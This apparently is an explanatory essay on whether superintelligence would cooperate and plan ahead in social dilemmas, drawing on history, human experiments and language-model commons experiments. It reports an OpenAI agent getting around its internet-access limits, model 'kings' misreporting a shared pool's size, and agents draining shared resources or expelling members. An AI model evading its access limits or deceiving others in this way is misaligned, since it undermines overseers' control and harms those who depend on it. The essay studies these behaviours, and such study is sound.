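New technology helped in all four cases. Engineers made petrol that didn't need lead, chemists replaced CFCs, and new crop varieties and contraceptives eased population pressure. Solar panels and wind turbines are replacing coal. A superintelligence could presumably invent such things faster, so it might not need much restraint or cooperation.

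In *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, Heinberg (2025) thinks substitutes help only "at the margins" and that people must limit their numbers and consumption. In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) calls climate change a problem of willpower. He imagines a $15 trillion superintelligence that tells its makers to cut emissions, which they already knew they should do. Both underrate invention. Substitutes almost eliminated leaded petrol and CFCs, and people need less willpower to solve a problem when the solution is cheaper.

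However, the cost has to fall a long way. In the ten-factory example, each factory's waste does 100 of damage but costs that factory only 10. If a superintelligence cut the price of a filter from 60 to 20, ten filters would cost 200 and prevent 1,000 of damage, but each owner acting alone would still lose 10 by fitting one. The owners would all fit filters without an agreement only if the price fell below 10. If the waste harmed only the village downstream, they would switch to a clean process on their own only if it were cheaper than the dirty one.

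Solar and wind power are now cheap substitutes for fossil fuels in many places, but they don't yet offset all the emissions from rising demand. By CSIRO's figures, solar, wind and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2026 than in 2025. That is two-thirds of the roughly 0.75 billion tonnes that rising demand would otherwise add. Even with faster construction, clean technology may offset only 64–79% of such growth by 2028, We Demain reports. Old power stations and cars also remain in use because their owners have already paid for them.

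Substitutes can also cause harm. CFCs replaced poisonous gases but damaged the ozone layer. The first widely used replacements for CFCs damaged it too, though less, and in 1992 governments agreed to phase them out. Many of the gases that replaced those do not damage the ozone layer but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use. The new wheat needed more fertiliser, which polluted rivers, and more water, which depleted groundwater. A superintelligence might foresee more of these effects than Midgley did, but it would still need a reason to care about them. Alcohol could also stop engine knocking, but lead was used instead because it was more profitable, despite the harm to public health.

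### One intelligent species

In 1995 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Ernst Mayr debated whether humans should expect to find intelligent life elsewhere, in an exchange that Heinberg quotes in part. Sagan wrote that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes this, because useful features such as eyes have evolved dozens of times, while high intelligence has evolved only once and millions of species do well without it. He suggested that natural selection may not favour high intelligence, or that such intelligence may be extremely hard to acquire, partly because brains need so much energy.

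Heinberg goes further, saying Mayr concluded that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation. The passages Heinberg quotes don't establish that. A trait can be rare because it is hard to evolve and still be excellent for survival once a species has it. Mayr's argument is about how often intelligence appears, not whether an intelligent species later harms itself through problems such as pollution.

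Human history answers part of that question. Humans have foreseen serious harms and gone on causing them, but they have also stopped some of these harms, so high intelligence guarantees neither restraint nor ruin. A single species is too small a sample to show how likely either outcome is. Human survival so far is not very reassuring either, because only a species that had survived could consider the question.

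It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to a superintelligence. Humans might be clever enough to invent CFCs and leaded petrol but not to manage them, while a superintelligence might be able to do both. The ozone case gives this idea some support, but leaded petrol and carbon dioxide give it less, since people understood enough to act long before they did.

### The AI developers' own dilemma

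Some of the companies trying to build superintelligence say they face a dilemma of this kind. A company that stops alone loses money and influence, and a rival may create the danger anyway. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

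On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI (2026) described its three proposals in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*: place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Matching another company's commitment is a sensible way to start an agreement, because no company has to go much further than the others.

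Slowing AI development was harder. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

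But a company can stop on its own when it wants to. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This is consistent with the dilemma, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control threatens that developer directly. OpenAI therefore had a private reason to pause, like the factory owner whose own machinery needs clean water.

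"We cannot slow down alone" is also a convenient thing for a company to believe. A factory owner who never meant to fit a filter could say he was waiting for the other nine, and it would be hard to prove him wrong. Support for binding rules would be better evidence, since a company that really cannot slow down alone should want a rule that also binds its rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is not conclusive, because a large company may welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

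## Experiments with people: are more intelligent people more far-sighted and cooperative?

In experiments, unlike in the historical cases, researchers can compare people who differ in intelligence. They test people's intelligence, put them in a social dilemma or offer them a choice between money now and more money later, and see whether those with higher scores choose differently. Comparisons of countries' average IQs are much less reliable, because many national figures come from small or unrepresentative samples and some are guesses based on neighbouring countries.

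### Games with a future

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. In one version, both players get 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. Defecting therefore earns more points in a single round, whatever the other player does. But if the same two people play several rounds, each can punish a defection by defecting later.

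*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) gathered the results of repeated prisoner's dilemmas run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. The economics blog post *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017) puts the number of studies at 36. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test then marked out of 1,600. But Jones compared universities, not individual players, and students at selective universities differ from others in more than intelligence. For example, they tend to come from richer families.

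Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided much of this problem by sorting students within one English university. They gave the students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later in separate high-scoring and low-scoring groups, which were otherwise similar, without telling them how they had divided them. Each student played many matches for real money with the points given above, each time with a new partner from the same group. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Across all versions of the experiment, the 792 students earned about £20 each.

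The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As the session went on, cooperation rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. This is the strongest evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate in a social dilemma.

Other students played in mixed groups, where cooperation rose among both high and low scorers. Low scorers did better in these groups than among themselves, and by the end they earned about as much as the high scorers, so the high scorers do not seem to have exploited them.

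### Consistency rather than kindness

The arithmetic of the game explains why cooperation was worth the risk. Suppose a player cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. The table compares that player's expected points with those of a player who always defects:

| Average length of match | Partner's strategy | Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
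| 4 rounds | Cooperates until betrayed | 192 | 125 |
| 4 rounds | Always defects | 87 | 100 |
| 2 rounds | Cooperates until betrayed | 96 | 75 |
| 2 rounds | Always defects | 37 | 50 |

In the longer matches, a player who starts by cooperating gains 67 points with a like-minded partner and loses 13 with a constant defector. So cooperating is the better bet if the chance of a like-minded partner is more than 13 in 80, or about 16%. Proto and colleagues estimate that about half the players in the low-scoring groups were using a conditional strategy of this general kind by the end of the session. Another 44% were still defecting every time, although the conditional strategies paid 28% more.

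High scorers did not seem kinder. In a questionnaire, the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. The researchers also sorted some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often at the start of matches, but their overall lead was small by the end of the session.

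What distinguished the high scorers was that they followed a strategy consistently. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points at once and risked losing 23 in each later round. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone knows a rule and can even state it but fails to apply it. They model the chance of such an error as

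1/(1 + e^(λD)),

where D is the total cost of the error, including its effect on later rounds, and λ rises with intelligence. When λ is zero, the player might as well toss a coin. When it is large, the player almost never makes an expensive mistake.

The data fit this formula only loosely. The effect of intelligence depended less on the size of D than on whether the error brought an immediate reward. In the stag hunt game, where a player who abandons a successful partnership immediately loses points, the two groups cooperated about equally.

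Small differences in consistency can have large effects. If each player slips in 2% of rounds, a four-round match has an 85% chance of having no slips. If each slips in 10% of rounds, the chance is only 43%. One defection usually provokes another. The high scorers were also at least as ready as the low scorers to punish a defection, so their partners had more reason to keep cooperating.

### When there is little or no future

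Proto and colleagues also ran matches in which the chance of another round was only 50%, so a match lasted two rounds on average. Cooperation could still benefit players, but it was now worth trying only if the chance of a like-minded partner was at least about 38%. The gap between high and low scorers almost disappeared, and cooperation was low in both groups apart from one unusual session.

In a single round, a player who cares only about points has no reason to cooperate. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports a laboratory experiment with that result. It is only one experiment, and Proto and colleagues cite another that suggests the opposite. In 2009, Burks and others had people play a game in which one player could entrust money to another, who was free to keep it. More intelligent players entrusted more, although game theory predicts that a selfish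 partner would return nothing. As the second player, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who had not.

Intelligence therefore seems to help people most when a game already gives them a long-run reason to cooperate. It is less clear that it helps when they must first create that reason, as the ten factory owners would have to do by agreeing on penalties, because none of these players could change the rules.

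### Patience

More intelligent people are also somewhat more patient. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies in which people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. The average correlation between intelligence and the tendency to discount later rewards was −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the more intelligent half has about a 57% chance of being in the more patient half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The correlation was weaker in studies where chance determined whether people received what they had chosen.

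The link between intelligence and willingness to wait is real but modest. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues, in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, call its basis uncertain and examine whether working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, plays a part. Money may matter too, since more intelligent people tend to earn more and can more easily afford to wait.

More intelligent people may seem more patient partly because they are better at arithmetic. Suppose an experimenter offers £100 today or £110 in a month. A return of 10% a month is better than any bank account offers, so even an impatient person with savings should wait for the £110 and spend £100 of the savings now. A more intelligent person is more likely to notice this, even if they care no more about next month than anyone else does. A superintelligence would notice it too, but could still care much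 less about the future than about the present.

### Four people and one stock

Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, used a game that is closer to the lake than the prisoner's dilemma is, because players share a resource they can deplete. Groups of four collected tokens worth 2 cents each from a shared screen, and new tokens appeared at a rate that depended on how many were left on it. The game had six rounds of three minutes, and players could message one another before each round. After the third round, the growth rate halved without warning for some groups and doubled for others.

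The researchers measured each group's general intelligence by its average score on college entrance tests. To measure social intelligence, the ability to work out what other people think and intend, they gave each player a test based on a short story. They used the lowest score in the group because they reasoned that one person who misreads the others can spoil everyone's cooperation.

To see how the two abilities worked together, Baggio and colleagues fitted a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

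T = a + bG + cS − dGS.

Here T is the share of each round that the group spent looking at an empty screen because it had taken everything, G is general intelligence and S is social intelligence. The estimates of b, c and d were all positive. T therefore changes with G at a rate of b − dS, which is positive when S is low and negative when S is high. In groups whose resource deteriorated halfway through, more general intelligence went with faster depletion if social intelligence was low and slower depletion if it was high.

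Baggio and colleagues suggest that a group of clever people who are bad at reading one another sees how to collect tokens quickly but fails to renegotiate when tokens become scarce. Groups had less to argue about when tokens were becoming more plentiful. In those groups, the effect of the two abilities on depletion was not significant, and those with high general intelligence came closer to the largest possible harvest.

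This result is weaker evidence than the experiment by Proto and colleagues. Baggio and colleagues did not sort people into groups by ability, so another difference between the groups could explain the result, although they accounted for several, including trust and the number of messages. An effect that depends on a combination of two traits is also harder to establish than the effect of a single trait.

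If the result is right, it is fairly good news about superintelligence, which by most definitions would be far better than humans at understanding others as well as at solving technical problems. However, the story test measured only whether people could work out others' intentions. Someone could use this skill to reassure the other three while taking their tokens, and a superintelligence could do this much better than a student.

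### Clever people and convenient beliefs

An agent must also judge evidence fairly to avoid harming itself. A factory owner who doesn't want to buy a filter has a reason to find fault with research linking the factory's pollution to dead fish. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed experiments on this tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side and concluded that it has very little relation to intelligence.

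In one experiment, American students learned that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students learned the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students were just as biased as the rest. In another study, the same researchers looked at 15 issues on which people's answers tended to favour their own side, and the more intelligent people were no less biased on any of them.

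Most of the people in these studies were university students, so the range of ability was narrow. Intelligence did help when the experimenters explicitly told people to set their opinions aside. The more intelligent participants apparently could correct for their bias but did not see that they needed to. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes a similar pattern for several other errors, such as letting the wording of a choice affect the decision.

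More knowledgeable people can even disagree more widely. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. The high scorers were very slightly less worried than the low scorers, though they should have been more worried if ignorance were the main reason for lack of concern.

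The overall average combined people with very different views. Those who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk 7.4 on average, and those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated it 3.15. People with higher scores were slightly more concerned in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the second (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore wider among better-informed people, and the same was true for nuclear power.

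Kahan and colleagues explain this as a social dilemma. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. An oil worker in Oklahoma and an English professor in Boston each do best to believe what their colleagues believe, and the cleverer they are, the better they can explain away evidence against those beliefs. If everyone does this, a society can fail to respond to a danger that its scientists understand well. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist quoted in Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, says some of the most science-literate critics listen to experts only to prepare counterarguments.

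Later research supports the pattern more than the explanation. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in another American survey that better-educated people were more divided about climate change and human evolution, but found little division over genetically modified food. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have since argued that such results need not come from a wish to fit in, because people who start with different beliefs and trust different sources can come to disagree more by thinking carefully and in good faith. The correlations are also tiny, and a single survey cannot show that more knowledge would have changed anyone's mind.

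A lone superintelligence would have no colleagues to please, so it wouldn't misjudge a risk for that reason. But it could still have other biases, and these studies suggest that intelligence alone might not correct a bias that nobody had pointed out.

### From students to superintelligence

The forum post *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* objects that Jones's sample contains only humans, so it has no implications for an AI or alien without human motives. This goes a little too far, because Proto and colleagues' players cooperated to earn more, and those with high intelligence scores did better because they made fewer slips. Two superintelligences that wanted only points would have the same reason to cooperate in the longer matches, and would presumably slip very rarely.

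But making fewer slips can increase cooperation only so much. The best student groups were already cooperating in 80–90% of rounds, so a superintelligence could not improve much on them in this game. In a game where defecting gives a higher score even in the long run, a player who never slipped would defect every time. The students also stood to win about £20, and defecting could add at most 13 points to a player's score in any one round. A superintelligence that could take a whole stock at once would face a far greater temptation.

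Human motives do matter when a game has several good outcomes and the players must settle on one. Proto and colleagues assume that people look for a simple, efficient outcome that gives both players about the same. Students who have grown up sharing things may reach such an outcome without discussion, but two superintelligences might each hold out for the larger share. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found something similar among students who learned about each other's intelligence. In a game where each player preferred a different outcome but both lost if they failed to agree, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, which disrupted coordination.

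Disclosing players' intelligence also reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners they knew to be less able. A superintelligence would know that it was more able than the people it dealt with. It might reasonably expect them to be inconsistent and decide that cooperating with them was not worth the risk.

All these students also had equal power, so the experiments do not test how intelligent players treat someone who cannot retaliate. A low scorer whose partner defected could defect in return and lower that partner's score by 23 points a round, so even a selfish high scorer had a reason to treat low scorers well. The village downstream of the factory has no such power over the owner, and people might have none over a superintelligence.

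## Experiments with AI agents: looking after a shared resource

Researchers can have AI systems play the lake's users and choose the goal each one pursues. Most of these experiments use language-model agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving a single reply. Each turn, an agent reads a description of the resource, decides how much to take, and must then manage with what is left.

### GovSim

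*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later experiments have reused or adapted. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tonnes it never recovers. A run lasts up to twelve months. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds who share a pasture or factory owners whose production pollutes a shared river.

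Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each catch 10 tonnes a month without reducing the stock, or 120 tonnes each over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get an average of 20 tonnes each and nothing more. Even a selfish agent has little reason to overfish early. If the other four take 10 tonnes each in the first month, it can take the remaining 60, but that is half of what it would get by taking 10 a month all year. It would get even more by taking 10 a month until the last month and then taking 60.

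Most of the 15 models emptied the resource almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, making it last the full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 47% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and the original GPT-4 in 7%. None of the other models in the main results managed it once. More powerful models generally did better. Claude 3 Opus, for example, made the resource last far longer than the two weaker Claude 3 models did. But the larger and smaller versions of Llama 3 both emptied it in the first month of every run.

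The weaker models seem to have failed partly because they could not predict the results of their choices. Piatti and colleagues tested the models separately on the skills involved. One test asked a model to choose a sustainable catch without consulting anyone, and scores on it accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the resource lasted. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time on this test. They did better in the simulation because they could talk to each other and usually agreed on a safe limit. When the researchers stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by 22%.

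The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This applied an idea from moral philosophy, that we should judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. With the warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The agents could act on this consequence once they were told about it, although they had failed to work it out themselves. The warning included the correct amount, so they may have benefited more from the arithmetic than from the moral idea.

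The good behaviour was also easily disrupted. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o shared the resource for three months before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less, but in others the resource collapsed.

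### A reserve that selfish agents should have saved

Nobody calculated how a perfectly informed selfish agent would have behaved in GovSim, so its AI agents cannot be compared with one. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a shared store of electricity.

Four copies of one model each run something like a house with solar panels. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if each stores all its spare electricity in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, which makes 11 kWh a night for the four together. To cover the shortfall, they can draw on a shared reserve, switch off some equipment or use the public grid. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own service going throughout the run. They also warn that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for everyone, but do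 not ask anyone to preserve it. The agents cannot communicate with each other or see what the others have drawn, and they do not know that the run will last 24 rounds.

The reserve refills by the same rule as the singleton's lake. It holds 60 kWh, starts at 30, and refills fastest when half full. The researchers varied the growth rate so that the agents' combined need ranged from 80% to 120% of the maximum refill rate. The table gives the average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level, where 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two columns show the shortfall that calculated self-interest would have produced with a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.90 a round.

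| Need as a share of fastest renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Calculated, 0.95 | Calculated, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

All three models looked after the reserve when it could meet their needs but ran it down when it could not. In the scarcest case, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the fastest rate at which the reserve could renew itself (1.04 for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini). The reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, and the agents emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs.

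A small excess can do this because renewal slows as the reserve shrinks. In the scarcest case, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.2 kWh a day, one of 20 gains 8.1, and one of 10 gains only 5.1. Agents that keep drawing the same amount therefore empty it faster and faster. The agents were themselves affected by the damage they caused. More than 90% of the electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

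At the start, the agents would have needed to cut their use only slightly to make the supply last. The four needed 11 kWh a night and could have drawn about 9.2 kWh indefinitely, so each had to give up less than half a kWh, or about 5% of its night-time use.

The calculated results show that the reserve ran out because of a failure of foresight as well as of incentives. In the great fish war, even users who foresee everything overfish. Here, four selfish agents that gave enough weight to later rounds would have kept the reserve healthy without any agreement. The models behaved more like selfish agents with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92.

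That behaviour might have been less foolish than it looks. The agents did not know how long the run would last, and an agent that thought each round had a 10% chance of being the last would have reason to use a discount factor of 0.90. The calculation also covers only simple strategies, such as requesting a fixed share of one's need every night, and its equilibrium is approximate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the same pattern could have come from poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate, and that their data are not enough to distinguish these causes.

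They also repeated the scarcest case with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.455 to 0.102 with the same incentives, which suggests it had been planning badly. GPT and Grok did no better.

### Asking the right questions

More thought may help only if an agent thinks about the right things. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and changed only the steps it had to reason through before acting. The five agents could not talk to one another. As a group, they could collect 600 units over the year by harvesting steadily, or 100 by emptying the resource in the first month.

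The group collected 155 units on average when each agent reasoned about the situation and chose the most useful action, and 207 when each first predicted what the others would do and then chose its best response. This was still a poor result, because an agent that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take a lot first. All five were copies of the same model, so they tended to form the same expectation and act on it together.

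The researchers' own format raised the total to 400 units. It prompted each agent to consider whether the work was already divided, and whether the task required the agents to act together, take separate shares or take turns. In GovSim, whatever one agent takes is lost to the rest, so the format led each agent to work out a division and keep to its own share. When the researchers removed the question about who owned what, the total fell to 242 because the agents divided the whole stock instead of the amount they could safely harvest.

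This experiment is encouraging because the model did much better without being more intelligent. But people wrote the format, and it gave the agents much of the answer. Without a rule for sharing, the copies of the model behaved like separate owners, because GovSim rewards each one for its own harvest.

A much more intelligent system might think of such a rule without help. None of the models in these experiments was among the strongest available by October 2026, and several were small, cheap versions of larger ones. If poor planning causes most of the failures, stronger models may avoid them.

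### When one agent has more power

Some failures occur even though the model can identify what it ought to do. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original $120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what the group leaves. When the agents have equal power, each can take at most $30 a round.

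Under equal power, five of the six models in Borah's main results kept the pool from collapsing in every run, including GPT-4o, which had done so in only 53% of its GovSim runs. The model was much the same, so the difference probably comes from the game. In Borah's version, agents earn money from what they leave in the pool, and the $30 limit stops any one of them from emptying it. High scores in newer experiments therefore don't necessarily mean that newer models are more careful.

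Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last and could take everything that the other three, the peasants, had left. GPT-5 had sustained the pool in all five runs when the agents had equal power, but it failed in all five with a king, lasting fewer than four rounds on average. GPT-4o still succeeded every time. Across the eleven models tested, adding a king reduced the survival rate by 73%. In another version, the king also told the peasants the size of the pool, which they could not check. The kings in the main results gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

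A king who takes everything harms himself too. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes it all, he earns $25 and the game ends. If he takes $15, he earns $5 from that and another $15 from the $60 left in the pool. The pool then doubles back to $120. If every round went this way, he would earn $240 over twelve rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings nonetheless took 96% of what remained, on average, and ended every run in the first round.

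The same model had answered every question correctly on a separate test of how much an agent could sustainably take. When Borah asked all six models directly to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, they chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time, yet they could still fail to follow it in the game. The word "king" apparently did not explain the behaviour in the game, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved much the same when Borah replaced the titles with neutral names.

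Like a singleton, a king can take the whole resource, but he does not control the peasants. GPT-5's peasants took more than their fair share in 64% of their decisions, and they often wrote that restraint was pointless when the king could take the rest. A true singleton would not have this problem, but it could still make the king's mistake. Borah ran each version only five times per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

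### Agents that write their own laws

People have often saved a shared resource by agreeing on rules, and AI agents can try to do the same. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used an adaptation of GovSim in which five agents wrote laws as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. The agents voted on each proposal after a trial run, and the computer enforced those that passed. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short.

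Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each version 40 times. When fish were plentiful, the group completed all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them. The improvement is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Laws did not help when fish were scarce. In one version, the lake started full but its capacity gradually fell, and the agents could all survive only by saving during the good rounds. They managed this in 5% of runs, with or without laws. In a harsher version, the lake eventually produced 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation.

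The agents often proposed solving the problem by expelling someone, but they seldom passed such laws. When the trial run named the agent who would have to go, only 1.6% of these proposals became law. Rehm then put one expulsion law to a vote, presented in different ways. It won 8% of votes when it named a victim at once and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, with the victim not yet known.

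Longer reasoning raised success in the harsher version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every successful group had expelled at least one member. A store of 100 spare units raised success by the same amount, but ten of the eleven groups that succeeded kept all five members. The store gave groups enough to share, while longer reasoning mostly led them to reduce the number of members sharing. A group that saves a resource by expelling members has solved the problem only for those who remain. If AI agents governed a resource that people depended on, those people might lose their share.

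### Larger groups and imitation

These experiments involve four or five agents, but a popular AI assistant could have millions of users. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. To make this affordable, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write complete strategies as computer programs, which then played without further input from the models. The models were told to write half the strategies to serve the group and half to be selfish.

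One of the three games involves a renewable stock. In each of 20 rounds, each player takes either a modest share or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest share, the stock recovers fully, but if everyone takes the double share from a full stock, it disappears for good. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every group size when they played only among themselves. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only about half of the possible benefit, even with no selfish players.

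Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could switch models and instructions. From time to time, each user compared results with another and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on how many users shared each stock:

| Users sharing a stock | Users with group-minded assistants | Share of possible benefit achieved |
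|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

The arithmetic of the game helps explain the difference. If one user takes double the share of the others, who hold back, the next round's stock falls by about 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64. A greedy user in a small group soon suffers the damage, and a small group of only restrained users does visibly better than others, so people copy it. In a large group, greedy users nearly always earn more than the restrained users beside them. The two other games, which have no renewable stock, also ended badly in groups of 64.

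Hanson and Pueyo describe this kind of selection. Better strategies might not prevent it, because a more capable selfish assistant would earn more and attract more imitators.

The simulation leaves out much that could help the players cooperate. They could not talk, identify who had taken too much, or choose an amount between a modest share and twice that. The models also wrote their strategies with little reasoning, and the researchers supplied the selfish instructions. Willis and colleagues suggest that reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do could support cooperation in large groups, but they did not test these.

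## Experiments with AI agents: reasoning and cooperation

Managing a shared resource takes both planning and restraint, so an agent that uses it up may lack either one. Simpler games have no resource levels to forecast, so they make it easier to see whether a model that reasons better also cooperates better. Many experiments with these games compare reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, with models that answer at once.

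### Reasoning models that kept their tokens

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a game that economists had already run with people. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. The computer multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven agents in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so each agent earned most by giving nothing. But if all seven gave all their tokens, each would get back 32.

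Each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the other agent one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from the other agent. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal. With the second allowance included, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

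| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

In the original 2006 study, people gave 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B matched them, and all four models without special training in reasoning gave more than any of the reasoning models. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, often explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. It also chose the group without rewards or punishments 72% of the time, whereas about 93% of the people had joined the other group by the end.

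When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it gave more but earned less. At the highest reasoning setting, it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed. Contributions always add to the total, and rewards only move tokens between agents, so the loss must have come from punishments, each of which destroys four tokens. However, the researchers ran the highest setting only once, so the trend may not be real.

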